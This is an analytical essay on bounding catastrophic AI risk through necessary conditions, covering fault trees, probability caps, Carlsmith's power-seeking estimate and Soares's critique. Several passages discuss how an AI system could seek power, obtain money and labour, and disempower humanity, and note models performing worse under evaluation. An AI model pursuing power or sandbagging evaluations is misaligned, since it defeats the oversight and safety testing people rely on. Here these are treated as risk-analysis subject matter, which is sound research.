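# Bounding AI threat scenarios by their constraints

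## Threat models and the shortage of evidence

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Threat models are routine in computer security, where one might describe how a criminal could use a stolen password to reach a company's payment system. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) write them for much larger harms, such as a terrorist group getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Most published assessments of such catastrophes start from what an AI system or an attacker could do. A smaller body of work starts from the obstacles that would remain and uses them to set upper limits on how likely or how severe the harm could be.

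The vocabulary varies between authors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole exercise risk modelling and divides it into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. It reserves "threat modelling" for scenarios with an adversary who intends harm. A wider sense of "threat modelling" is more useful here, because some AI scenarios have no human adversary.

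For half a century, engineers have estimated the risk of an accident by splitting it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied it to reactor accidents. Engineers can use a fault tree to work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, or an event tree to work forwards from an initial fault, branching wherever a safety system works or fails. Both depend on listing the possible failures in advance and knowing roughly how often each one occurs, and analysts can do little of either for AI catastrophes.

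### Why the evidence is thin

The most obvious reason for the shortage of evidence is that the events have not happened. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no such records for AI-enabled catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which might have been used instead, are poorly documented. Modellers therefore cannot show that their models are valid without waiting for a disaster to test them against. Smaller incidents provide limited help because estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers use AI more routinely, cases without it will also become harder to find, which will make it harder to judge what AI adds.

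Developers have plenty of test results, but these come from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, is one example. Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. A high mark on a biology exam is evidence about a model's knowledge, but not about whether anyone with bad intentions will use that knowledge or obtain whatever else they need.

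The score can also mislead about the capability itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cites multiple-choice tests that models can pass by using shortcuts and experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. It also cites a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. An evaluator who looks at one capability in isolation may overestimate the danger as easily as underestimate it.

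Secrecy further limits the evidence. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems found during training and the model's results on internal tests. Some also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders can't simply rebuild a model to check, because the cost of training the largest ones has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a sufficiently detailed threat model of an attack is partly a guide to carrying it out. The experts Jackson and colleagues consulted favoured publishing general findings while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. If that becomes the norm, public bounds on the worst scenarios will often depend on numbers that most readers cannot inspect.

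Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour in the year before February 2026. A trial with human participants can take months to recruit, run and write up, by which time the model it tested may have a successor. Surveys of policy become outdated too. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report lists version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company issued a substantially different version on 24 February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

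Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma." Acting early on weak evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for good evidence may leave society exposed.

### Three ways of coping

One response is to run experiments on the parts of the problem that can be tested. Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task when AI is added to the tools they already have. In a typical uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and ordinary tools such as a search engine, give a comparable group only the ordinary tools, and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues mention studies of novice hackers who attempt a set challenge with unrestricted access to a model. The comparison group matters because most of these threats existed before AI, and a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much it adds. Researchers have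 to stop well short of the harm, so they can measure how AI changes performance on a task but have to argue separately about how that affects the chance of a catastrophe.

Forecasters start from the historical record. They choose a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one they want to forecast, and look up the base rate, which is how often an event has occurred within that class. If a river has topped a certain height in four of the past hundred years, 4% is a sensible first guess at the chance that it will do so next year. With AI, the reference class is hard to choose. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could belong with earlier attacks on power grids, with large cyberattacks in general, or with the first uses of new weapons, and there is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate. Past frequencies are also a reliable guide only if the conditions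 that produced them still hold, and AI may be changing those conditions.

The remaining approach is to list what limits the harm. A constraint is a condition that must be met before a harm can occur or grow, and that might not be met. An attacker might need money, materials, practical skill and months without detection. If one of these is hard to obtain and every path to the harm requires it, the chance of obtaining it is an upper bound on the likelihood of the whole scenario, however easy the other steps become. This approach is appealing when evidence is scarce, because an analyst may know a lot about one obstacle and very little about the rest. Its weakness is that the bound covers only the paths that someone has thought of.

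Results from one of these approaches can inform the others. An uplift study can test whether AI loosens a particular constraint, and a base rate can indicate how often people overcame it without AI.

### Thresholds set by capability

AI companies have had to make release decisions before any of this has matured. They rely mainly on safety frameworks, public documents in which a developer names the dangers it will test for and the precautions it will take as its models improve. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, a research institute, that version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers committed to publishing such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety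 Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among the features they share.

The preference for capability is understandable, because developers can test what a model can do before release but cannot test the intentions of criminals or the defences of a power company. In OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. xAI and Magic tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. Cohere is an exception because it grades the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where customers will use the model.

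Many of the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The reviewers work at or with SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models, so their criteria favour that approach. They also graded what the documents promise, which may differ from what companies do, and some companies have since revised their documents. Still, no company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. This finding doesn't depend much on the choice of criteria.

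Even a sharper capability threshold would only mark the point at which a model might remove one obstacle, and the resulting danger depends on how many other obstacles remain. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the developers released the models with extra safeguards. That was a reasonable precaution, but the test results fell far short of an estimate of risk.

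Lawmakers have begun to write AI laws in terms of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company that tests its models for capabilities but is subject to such a law needs a threat model, an account of how those capabilities could lead to harm.

The European Union now asks for that account. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the pathways by which it could materialise, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines that phrase as "the forefront of relevant research,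 governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but names no method that would qualify. Estimates may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Signatories must still define the risk tiers they use for decisions by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk.

The Code is voluntary, and according to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the underlying duties are binding. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) put the start of enforcement one year later. Three months before enforcement was due to start, The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with researchers at Oxford, listed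 basic questions that were still open: what makes a practice state of the art, who should take part in deciding, and how to settle competing claims.

### How unsettled the methods are

The fullest picture of the disagreement comes from the workshop behind the 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues. It brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. The paper reviews five research traditions and finds each of them wanting:

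| Tradition | What it offers | Where it falls short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Splits an accident into failures with probabilities | Assumes that analysts can list the failures in advance |
| Catastrophic AI risk analysis | Describes how large harms might unfold | Mostly qualitative, with few ways to compare scenarios |
| Cybersecurity risk quantification | Estimates the frequency of attacks and the size of losses | Assumes human attackers with fairly stable habits |
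| Bayesian networks | Show how each variable depends on others | Become unwieldy, and need probabilities that experts struggle to supply |
| Risk thresholds and red lines | Name outcomes that nobody should accept | Largely lack numbers |

Two competing proposals combine these strands. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI break a scenario into how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete the chain of steps, and how much damage follows. They use historical data to set a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate a range for how far a given benchmark score should shift each number, and a computer samples repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Krystal Jackson and a different group of co-authors prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those whose probabilities depend on it. Their narrower aim is to judge whether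 the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a level at which a regulator should act. The diagram includes defences as separate variables, but its arrows cannot form loops, so without extensions it cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and Murray both helped write the workshop paper that compares the two designs, so they have an interest in the comparison, though the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of both.

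The experts did not settle which structure suits which risk, or how much detail the data can support. Most current models treat the probabilities of different steps as independent. This is convenient but probably wrong, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. Modelling these connections properly takes much more work as parameters are added, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form forty-five. The experts also disagreed about who should supply the estimates, as few people know both a field like cybersecurity and the state of AI. Some participants thought that generalist forecasters with good track records could stand in for them, while others doubted that generalists could judge a highly technical step in an attack. Another suggestion was to use language models in place of experts, which is circular when the question is how dangerous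 language models are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a broader paper from the same year, covers unsolved questions in risk management as a whole.

The workshop participants suspected that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on the true risk, because any model leaves out some scenarios. Someone who has to set a safety threshold needs an upper bound or a worst case. Reasoning from constraints could provide one, but it can also leave out scenarios.

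Constraint-based threat modelling is nonetheless rightly absent from the list of five traditions, because the name describes a pattern that recurs across published work, with no established school or standard procedure behind it. People who reason this way often do so in passing, under another name. Murray and colleagues use their scenario models to find bottleneck steps, where a countermeasure would do the most good. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, who have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, have assessors ask how each capability or field of knowledge could act as a bottleneck. Neither team set out to build a method for capping risk. Anyone comparing two published bounds must therefore first work out what each author counted as a limit.

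## What counts as a constraint and how constraints bound a scenario

Bounding a risk by its constraints relies, explicitly or not, on necessary conditions. A condition is necessary for a harm if the harm cannot happen without it, not merely if it would help. Suppose a thief wants to steal a painting from a museum. A van would be useful, but a thief who can carry the painting home on the train doesn't need one. The painting does have to be in the building that night, because even a skilled thief can't steal it from the museum if it has been lent out.

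Whether a condition is necessary also depends on the route, the complete sequence of steps from a starting point to the harm. A thief who comes in over the roof may need a ladder, but an employee who walks out with the painting does not. Both need the painting to be there. Only a condition that every route shares can limit the overall chance of theft, and people can easily mistake a requirement of the most familiar route for a requirement of all routes.

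### How constraints differ

A soft constraint is one that effort can overcome. A lock is a soft constraint because a thief's chance of getting through it rises with time and better tools. A hard constraint holds however much effort the thief makes. For example, no amount of effort lets the thief steal a painting that isn't there.

This matters when someone quotes a success rate as though it were fixed. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) imagine testers who get past an AI system's safety filter 30% of the time. They would treat that figure as partial evidence of how likely a real attacker is to get past the filter, and they tell assessors to consider how often the opportunity will arise. Someone who can make ten independent attempts at 30% each has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A soft constraint therefore usefully caps likelihood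 only if something also limits the number of attempts.

Constraints also differ in origin. A painting's weight is a natural limit, since nobody chose it to stop thieves. An alarm is a safeguard, which the museum can improve or forget to switch on. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes both kinds among the obstacles facing an AI system that tries to take power from people. The natural limits include the laboratories, workers and physical experiments that developing new technology can require, and the billions of dollars that a semiconductor factory costs. Monitoring by governments, banks and the operators of computing clusters is a safeguard, so it bounds a scenario only while someone maintains it. Carlsmith adds that a system's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, so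 a level of skill that is ample in one decade may be useless in another.

A constraint can limit how likely a harm is or how severe it can be. An alarm makes a theft less likely. The size of the thief's van may not affect the likelihood, but it limits how many paintings the museum can lose in one trip. An analyst can always restate a limit on severity as a limit on the likelihood of something worse. For example, if the van holds six paintings, the chance of losing seven in one trip is zero.

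A constraint binds if easing it would change the outcome, and is slack if easing it would change little. A thief might have a van that holds six paintings but only enough time to take down two. Time is then the binding constraint, and the van's capacity is slack because a bigger van would not get the thief a third painting.

### From conditions to a cap

Suppose that a route to some harm needs four conditions, A, B, C and D. The harm can happen by that route only in cases where all four hold, and every one of those cases is also a case where A holds. The same is true of B, C and D. So:

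P(A and B and C and D) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B), P(C) and P(D)

*The Conjunction Fallacy*, on the website Fallacy Files, illustrates the rule with US politics. Kamala Harris becoming the next president was at least as likely as Joe Biden being removed from office and Harris becoming president, because Biden's removal was only one of the ways she could become president. People can similarly mistake a more detailed threat scenario for a more probable one, because each added detail can make the story more convincing even though it can't make it more probable.

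This cap needs only one good number. To get a lower figure, an analyst has to multiply, and the rule for multiplying is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

"P(B given A)" is the probability of B in the cases where A already holds. The equation is always true. Multiplying the four plain probabilities gives the same answer if the conditions are independent, meaning that learning that some of them hold would not change the chance of the rest. Otherwise, the result can be far off. Multiplying only the first few factors in the correct equation still gives a valid upper bound, because the remaining factors cannot be greater than 1.

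With several routes, the chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is at most the sum:

P(harm) ≤ P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … for every route there is

The sum of the routes' chances double-counts cases in which two routes both succeed, so it tends to be somewhat high. If two independent routes have 10% and 20% chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 28%, while the sum is 30%. With dozens of routes, the sum may exceed 100% and no longer be a useful bound.

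Fault trees follow the same logic. As Jackson and colleagues explain, gates connect the accident to the lower-level failures behind it. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one. A route, as this section uses the term, corresponds roughly to a minimal cut set, which is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but only if all of them occur. If a failure appears in every minimal cut set, the accident can be no more probable than that failure.

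The gates also show how omissions affect a bound. If an analyst leaves an input out of an AND gate, the calculated probability is too high or unchanged, because the real accident also required that input. Overlooking a constraint therefore gives a bound that is looser than it could have been, but still valid. Leaving an input out of an OR gate makes the probability too low, so an analyst who overlooks a route may publish a false bound. Treating a helpful condition as a necessary one has the same effect, because it excludes routes that don't need the condition, like that of the thief on the train.

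### Four conditions at 10% each

If a route has four necessary conditions, each with a 10% chance of holding, the probability that all four hold is at most 10%. It is 10% if the conditions always hold or fail together, and 0.01% if they are independent. These probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, even though each condition has a 10% chance of holding in both cases.

Real conditions often share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a well-funded group takes an interest, and that each condition then has a 90% chance of holding. Without such a group, each has a chance of about 5.8%, which keeps the overall figure for each condition at 10%. Suppose also that, once it is settled whether the group exists, the conditions are independent. The chance that all four hold is then about 3.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the well-funded group. An analyst who multiplied 10% by itself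 four times would have judged every condition correctly and still been wrong by a factor of more than 300. (The error can run the other way. If the conditions tend to exclude one another, the true figure may be below 0.01%, or even zero.)

Touzet and colleagues review tools for handling such dependencies, including copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into one with a specified pattern of dependence. Someone still has to specify the pattern, and there is little to base it on for events that have never happened.

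Dependence also affects whether it makes sense to look for a single binding constraint. If the four conditions are independent, doubling the chance of any one of them doubles the chance of the harm, so none of them binds more than the others. But if anyone able to meet the hardest condition could also meet the other three, only the hardest condition limits the outcome, and easing the others changes nothing.

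If there is also a route that nobody listed, which needs none of the four conditions and has a 20% chance of leading to the harm, the total probability of the harm is at least 20%. The 10% cap then fails, even though everything the analyst believed about the original route was correct. An analyst who has no idea whether such a route exists cannot put any cap on the total.

One way to fix this is to explicitly estimate the chance of the unlisted routes. If their combined chance is at most 5%, the total is at most 15%. The estimate will be partly guesswork, but readers can see it and disagree with it. A more ambitious fix is to find a condition that every route must share, as RAND researchers attempt with four requirements for AI to cause human extinction. A shared condition covers even routes no one has imagined, provided it really is necessary and the reasoning behind its probability is correct.

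### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is a good test of the multiplication because he states every factor. He asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, loosely defining such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

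| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
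| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid. The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six factors unchanged.

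Each entry in the right-hand column is an upper limit on the ones below it. Readers who accept only the first three figures must put the chance by this route at 21% or less, whatever they think about the later steps. They can also substitute their own numbers, as Carlsmith invites them to do for the first premise. Someone who is now sure that such systems will exist well before 2070 would replace 65% with 100%, which gives a product of 7.9% if the other figures stay the same.

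Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. The 5% is therefore not an upper bound on that risk, or on AI risk as a whole. For example, developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also acknowledges that his numbers are rough. The product of the premises' probabilities ranged from about 1% with optimistic figures to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

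### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low, partly because of his method. Soares suggests that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. The result for an argument with n steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith presents both a three-step and a six-step version, and Soares finds it suspicious that 5% falls neatly between those two defaults.

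Soares also tried the exercise on himself. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version, choosing numbers off the cuff, he got 69%, eight points lower. This was one informal trial, but adding steps lowered his estimate even though he was actively on guard against this effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the same institute, named the problem and applied the name to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

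Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier stages have been passed. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Even people who know about the first habit find it hard to break, because imagining that Trump has won four times does not shift their beliefs as much as watching him do it.

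Silver's case is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, and says the error was more likely in the probabilities for the last two stages. Correcting only their combined probability, from 25% to 74%, raises the original forecast for Trump from 1.6% to 4.6%. He would still have been unlikely to win, but candidates with chances that low sometimes do.

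Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them far less likely; he put physical revival, for instance, below 0.1%. He conceded that it is hard to take full account of an imagined string of successes, and that his first attempt had included so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

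Kaufman defends the method by pointing to businesses, which routinely estimate how many people will complete each step on the way to a purchase and multiply the results. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post adds that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did the same thing all the time. These are useful counterexamples, but a business can measure each step and quickly find out if it was wrong, which nobody can do for the disempowerment of humanity. Neither side has counted how often the method succeeds, and Kaufman ended by asking readers for more cases.

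Carlsmith answered Soares in comments alongside the text. He argued that some claims do have many separate parts. For a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill is to divide an argument where its uncertainties are separate and to make any common cause its own premise. He thought three steps was about the minimum for his case, and doubted that routes outside his premises made up close to half of the total risk. But he conceded that a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be closer to full disempowerment than his fifth factor implied, and he was thinking of revising that factor.

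Soares also thought that anyone who lists what a catastrophe requires should list what survival requires. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that this result depends on whether all three are needed, and that humanity would surely have some chance with less time or a less competent research culture.

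That reply seems right, and any list of constraints has to pass the test it sets. Carlsmith's own list does better, though not perfectly. Almost any story of humanity losing control to AI includes a trillion dollars of damage, whereas a competent research culture is more like the thief's van. Soares's exercise is still useful because it shows how much an answer can depend on which outcome the author chose to break into steps.

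The criticism applies much less to a cap taken from the least likely condition. Adding 20 more stages at 50% each drives a product almost to zero, but leaves that cap at 50%. Silver's six stages would have supported a cap of 50% on Trump's chances, and nothing that happened later would have discredited it. However, caps of this kind are often too high to be of much use. The smallest of Carlsmith's factors, for example, gives a cap of 40%.

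Much of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares comes from a disagreement about whether people's reactions to smaller disasters would act as a constraint, which neither the choice of formula nor the number of steps can settle. In the three-step version, the last step is that misaligned systems, once deployed, disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives this step a probability of 20%, and Soares gives it 95%. Carlsmith expects people to react to smaller disasters, and cites the response to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic, a warning that cost about $10 trillion and that he expected governments to waste. He also thinks that few systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without being capable of killing everyone, so the warning may never come.

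### Constraints and missing capabilities

Some constraints are only missing capabilities described another way, and a sceptic might say that all of them are. For example, an AI system's inability to carry out a long plan without losing track is the same fact whether an analyst calls it a weakness or a constraint.

However, only the first of Carlsmith's premises is mainly about what AI systems can do. The rest concern incentives, the relative difficulty of building safe systems, developers' decisions, society's ability to recover and the value of what would be lost. Even a perfect capability evaluation would not settle most of these.

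Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests of AI systems establish only lower bounds on capability, because failing to draw out an ability does not show that it is absent. An analyst who wants to use a missing capability as a constraint needs an upper bound, a reason to think that the system's ability stops below some level. Such constraints are therefore among the hardest to defend. It is often easier to show that a factory takes years to build or that a material is scarce, and neither requires knowing the limits of the latest model.

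Soares would accept less of this distinction than Carlsmith. He thinks an AI system would mainly need very good thinking to overpower everyone else, since with an internet connection it could obtain money and hire people to do physical work. If he is right, most of the obstacles that Carlsmith lists separately, such as money, labour and computing power, depend on one underlying capability, and a system that had it could overcome those obstacles together. As with the four conditions that have a common cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would then produce a figure that is far too low. Carlsmith finds stories of an AI takeover much harder to tell without unlimited hacking ability or exotic new technology. The dispute is unresolved, so it is sensible for anyone who lists constraints to record which of them depend on the same capability.

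### Bottlenecks in probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have built some of this reasoning into their procedure for assessing AI risk, which comes with a workbook for recording scenarios, assumptions and estimates. The procedure uses "bottleneck" in two senses, only one of which concerns capping a risk.

The procedure starts with a search for hazards. Assessors take one aspect of the system or its surroundings, such as a reasoning skill, knowledge of cybersecurity, access to an outside tool or a weakness in society. They imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed and ask which new harms become possible. In effect, they treat each aspect in turn as the binding constraint and relax it. This helps them find more routes to harm, which matters because a missed route can invalidate a bound.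 But if two constraints each block a harm, relaxing either one alone will not reveal it. In more thorough versions of the procedure, assessors also examine aspects in pairs, which should catch some of these cases.

Bottlenecks do act as limits when the assessors estimate how likely a scenario is. They divide the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each, given the steps before it. In the simplest version, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if someone does. They may lower the estimate for the whole scenario if they can show that one step is an especially difficult prerequisite, or that the system lacks an ability the scenario requires. Wisakanto and colleagues offer this as a way to structure an argument and give no formula for how far a bottleneck should lower the estimate.

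The estimates are deliberately coarse, which avoids false precision. Assessors choose among six levels of severity and nine levels of likelihood, with likelihoods ranging from between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. But multiplying the estimates compounds their imprecision. If assessors know the likelihood of each of four steps only to within a factor of ten, they may know the product only to within a factor of ten thousand.

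Fault trees carry over imperfectly to AI systems. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system can fail in ways that no diagram shows, so an OR gate in the tree may be missing an input. They acknowledge that their procedure cannot fully deal with risks nobody has thought of. The procedure also has little track record, since the workbook they describe was an early version that had only begun testing with users.

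The workbook's method of combining scenarios also has a limitation, which is that it does not bound the total risk. The workbook converts each scenario's severity and likelihood into a risk level and reports the highest level, so that averaging does not hide a grave scenario among milder ones. This is reasonable for deciding what to work on first, but the chance that at least one scenario happens can be well above the chance of the likeliest one. If ten scenarios each have a 1% chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 10%, while the highest single chance is 1%.

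## How far a bound can be trusted

A calculated cap on a risk may be wrong because of an overlooked route to the harm, a wrong theory or an arithmetic error. The calculated figure is therefore the probability of the harm assuming the argument behind it is sound. When that figure is very small, the actual probability of the harm can be much higher.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the difference. Let X be the disaster and A the condition that the safety argument is sound:

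P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument convincing but allows a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so recalculating the original figure as one in a trillion would barely change the total. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible would barely lower it if the proof were as likely to be flawed.

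Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues report a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000 for biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. None of these figures measures the error rate in risk assessments, for which no reliable statistics existed, but they make it hard to trust a long argument to one part in a billion.

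Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, physicists considered whether it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions when they strike matter in space, and one team used the survival of stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

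The safety case had a gap. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a destroyed planet has no observers left. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held.

P(X given not A) is the hardest number in the formula to choose, because a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and many flawed arguments have true conclusions. Ord and colleagues concede that there is little basis for any particular value. Someone with no idea what value to use has to assume the maximum, 1, which makes the total at most the calculated bound plus the chance of a flaw. A reader who is 95% sure that an argument is sound, but knows nothing about the risk if it is flawed, can't use it to support a bound below 5%.

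According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The physics may well justify that number if every assumption holds, but nobody can be that sure of the assumptions.

Mangano's written analysis with Giddings was better defended because it used several arguments. It gave reasons to expect that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in a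 thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the earlier example, a second argument of this kind would cut the extra risk from one in a million to one in a billion. The gain is smaller if both arguments rely on the same theory.

Ord and colleagues accept that their paper could be wrong. They calculate that a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

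For larger probabilities, a small chance of error hardly matters. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, and that such figures have to come from the qualitative judgement of experts. But the chance of a flaw in that kind of judgement is unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand. Suppose an analyst caps a scenario at 5%, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the analyst missed something important, in which case the harm has a 25% chance of happening. The reader's figure should be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%. This adjustment is much smaller than a factor of a thousand, but it could easily change a decision.

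### Four bounds from other fields

Some bounds start from a known total. About 159,000 people in the United States died of lung cancer in 2000. Researchers had studied smoking, radon gas in homes and asbestos closely, but knew much less about causes such as diesel exhaust, arsenic and soot. Separate estimates for each cause can add up to more deaths than occurred. Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004), in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, used the known total as a constraint. If each death counts only once, the poorly understood causes can't account for more deaths than remain after subtracting those due to the well-understood causes.

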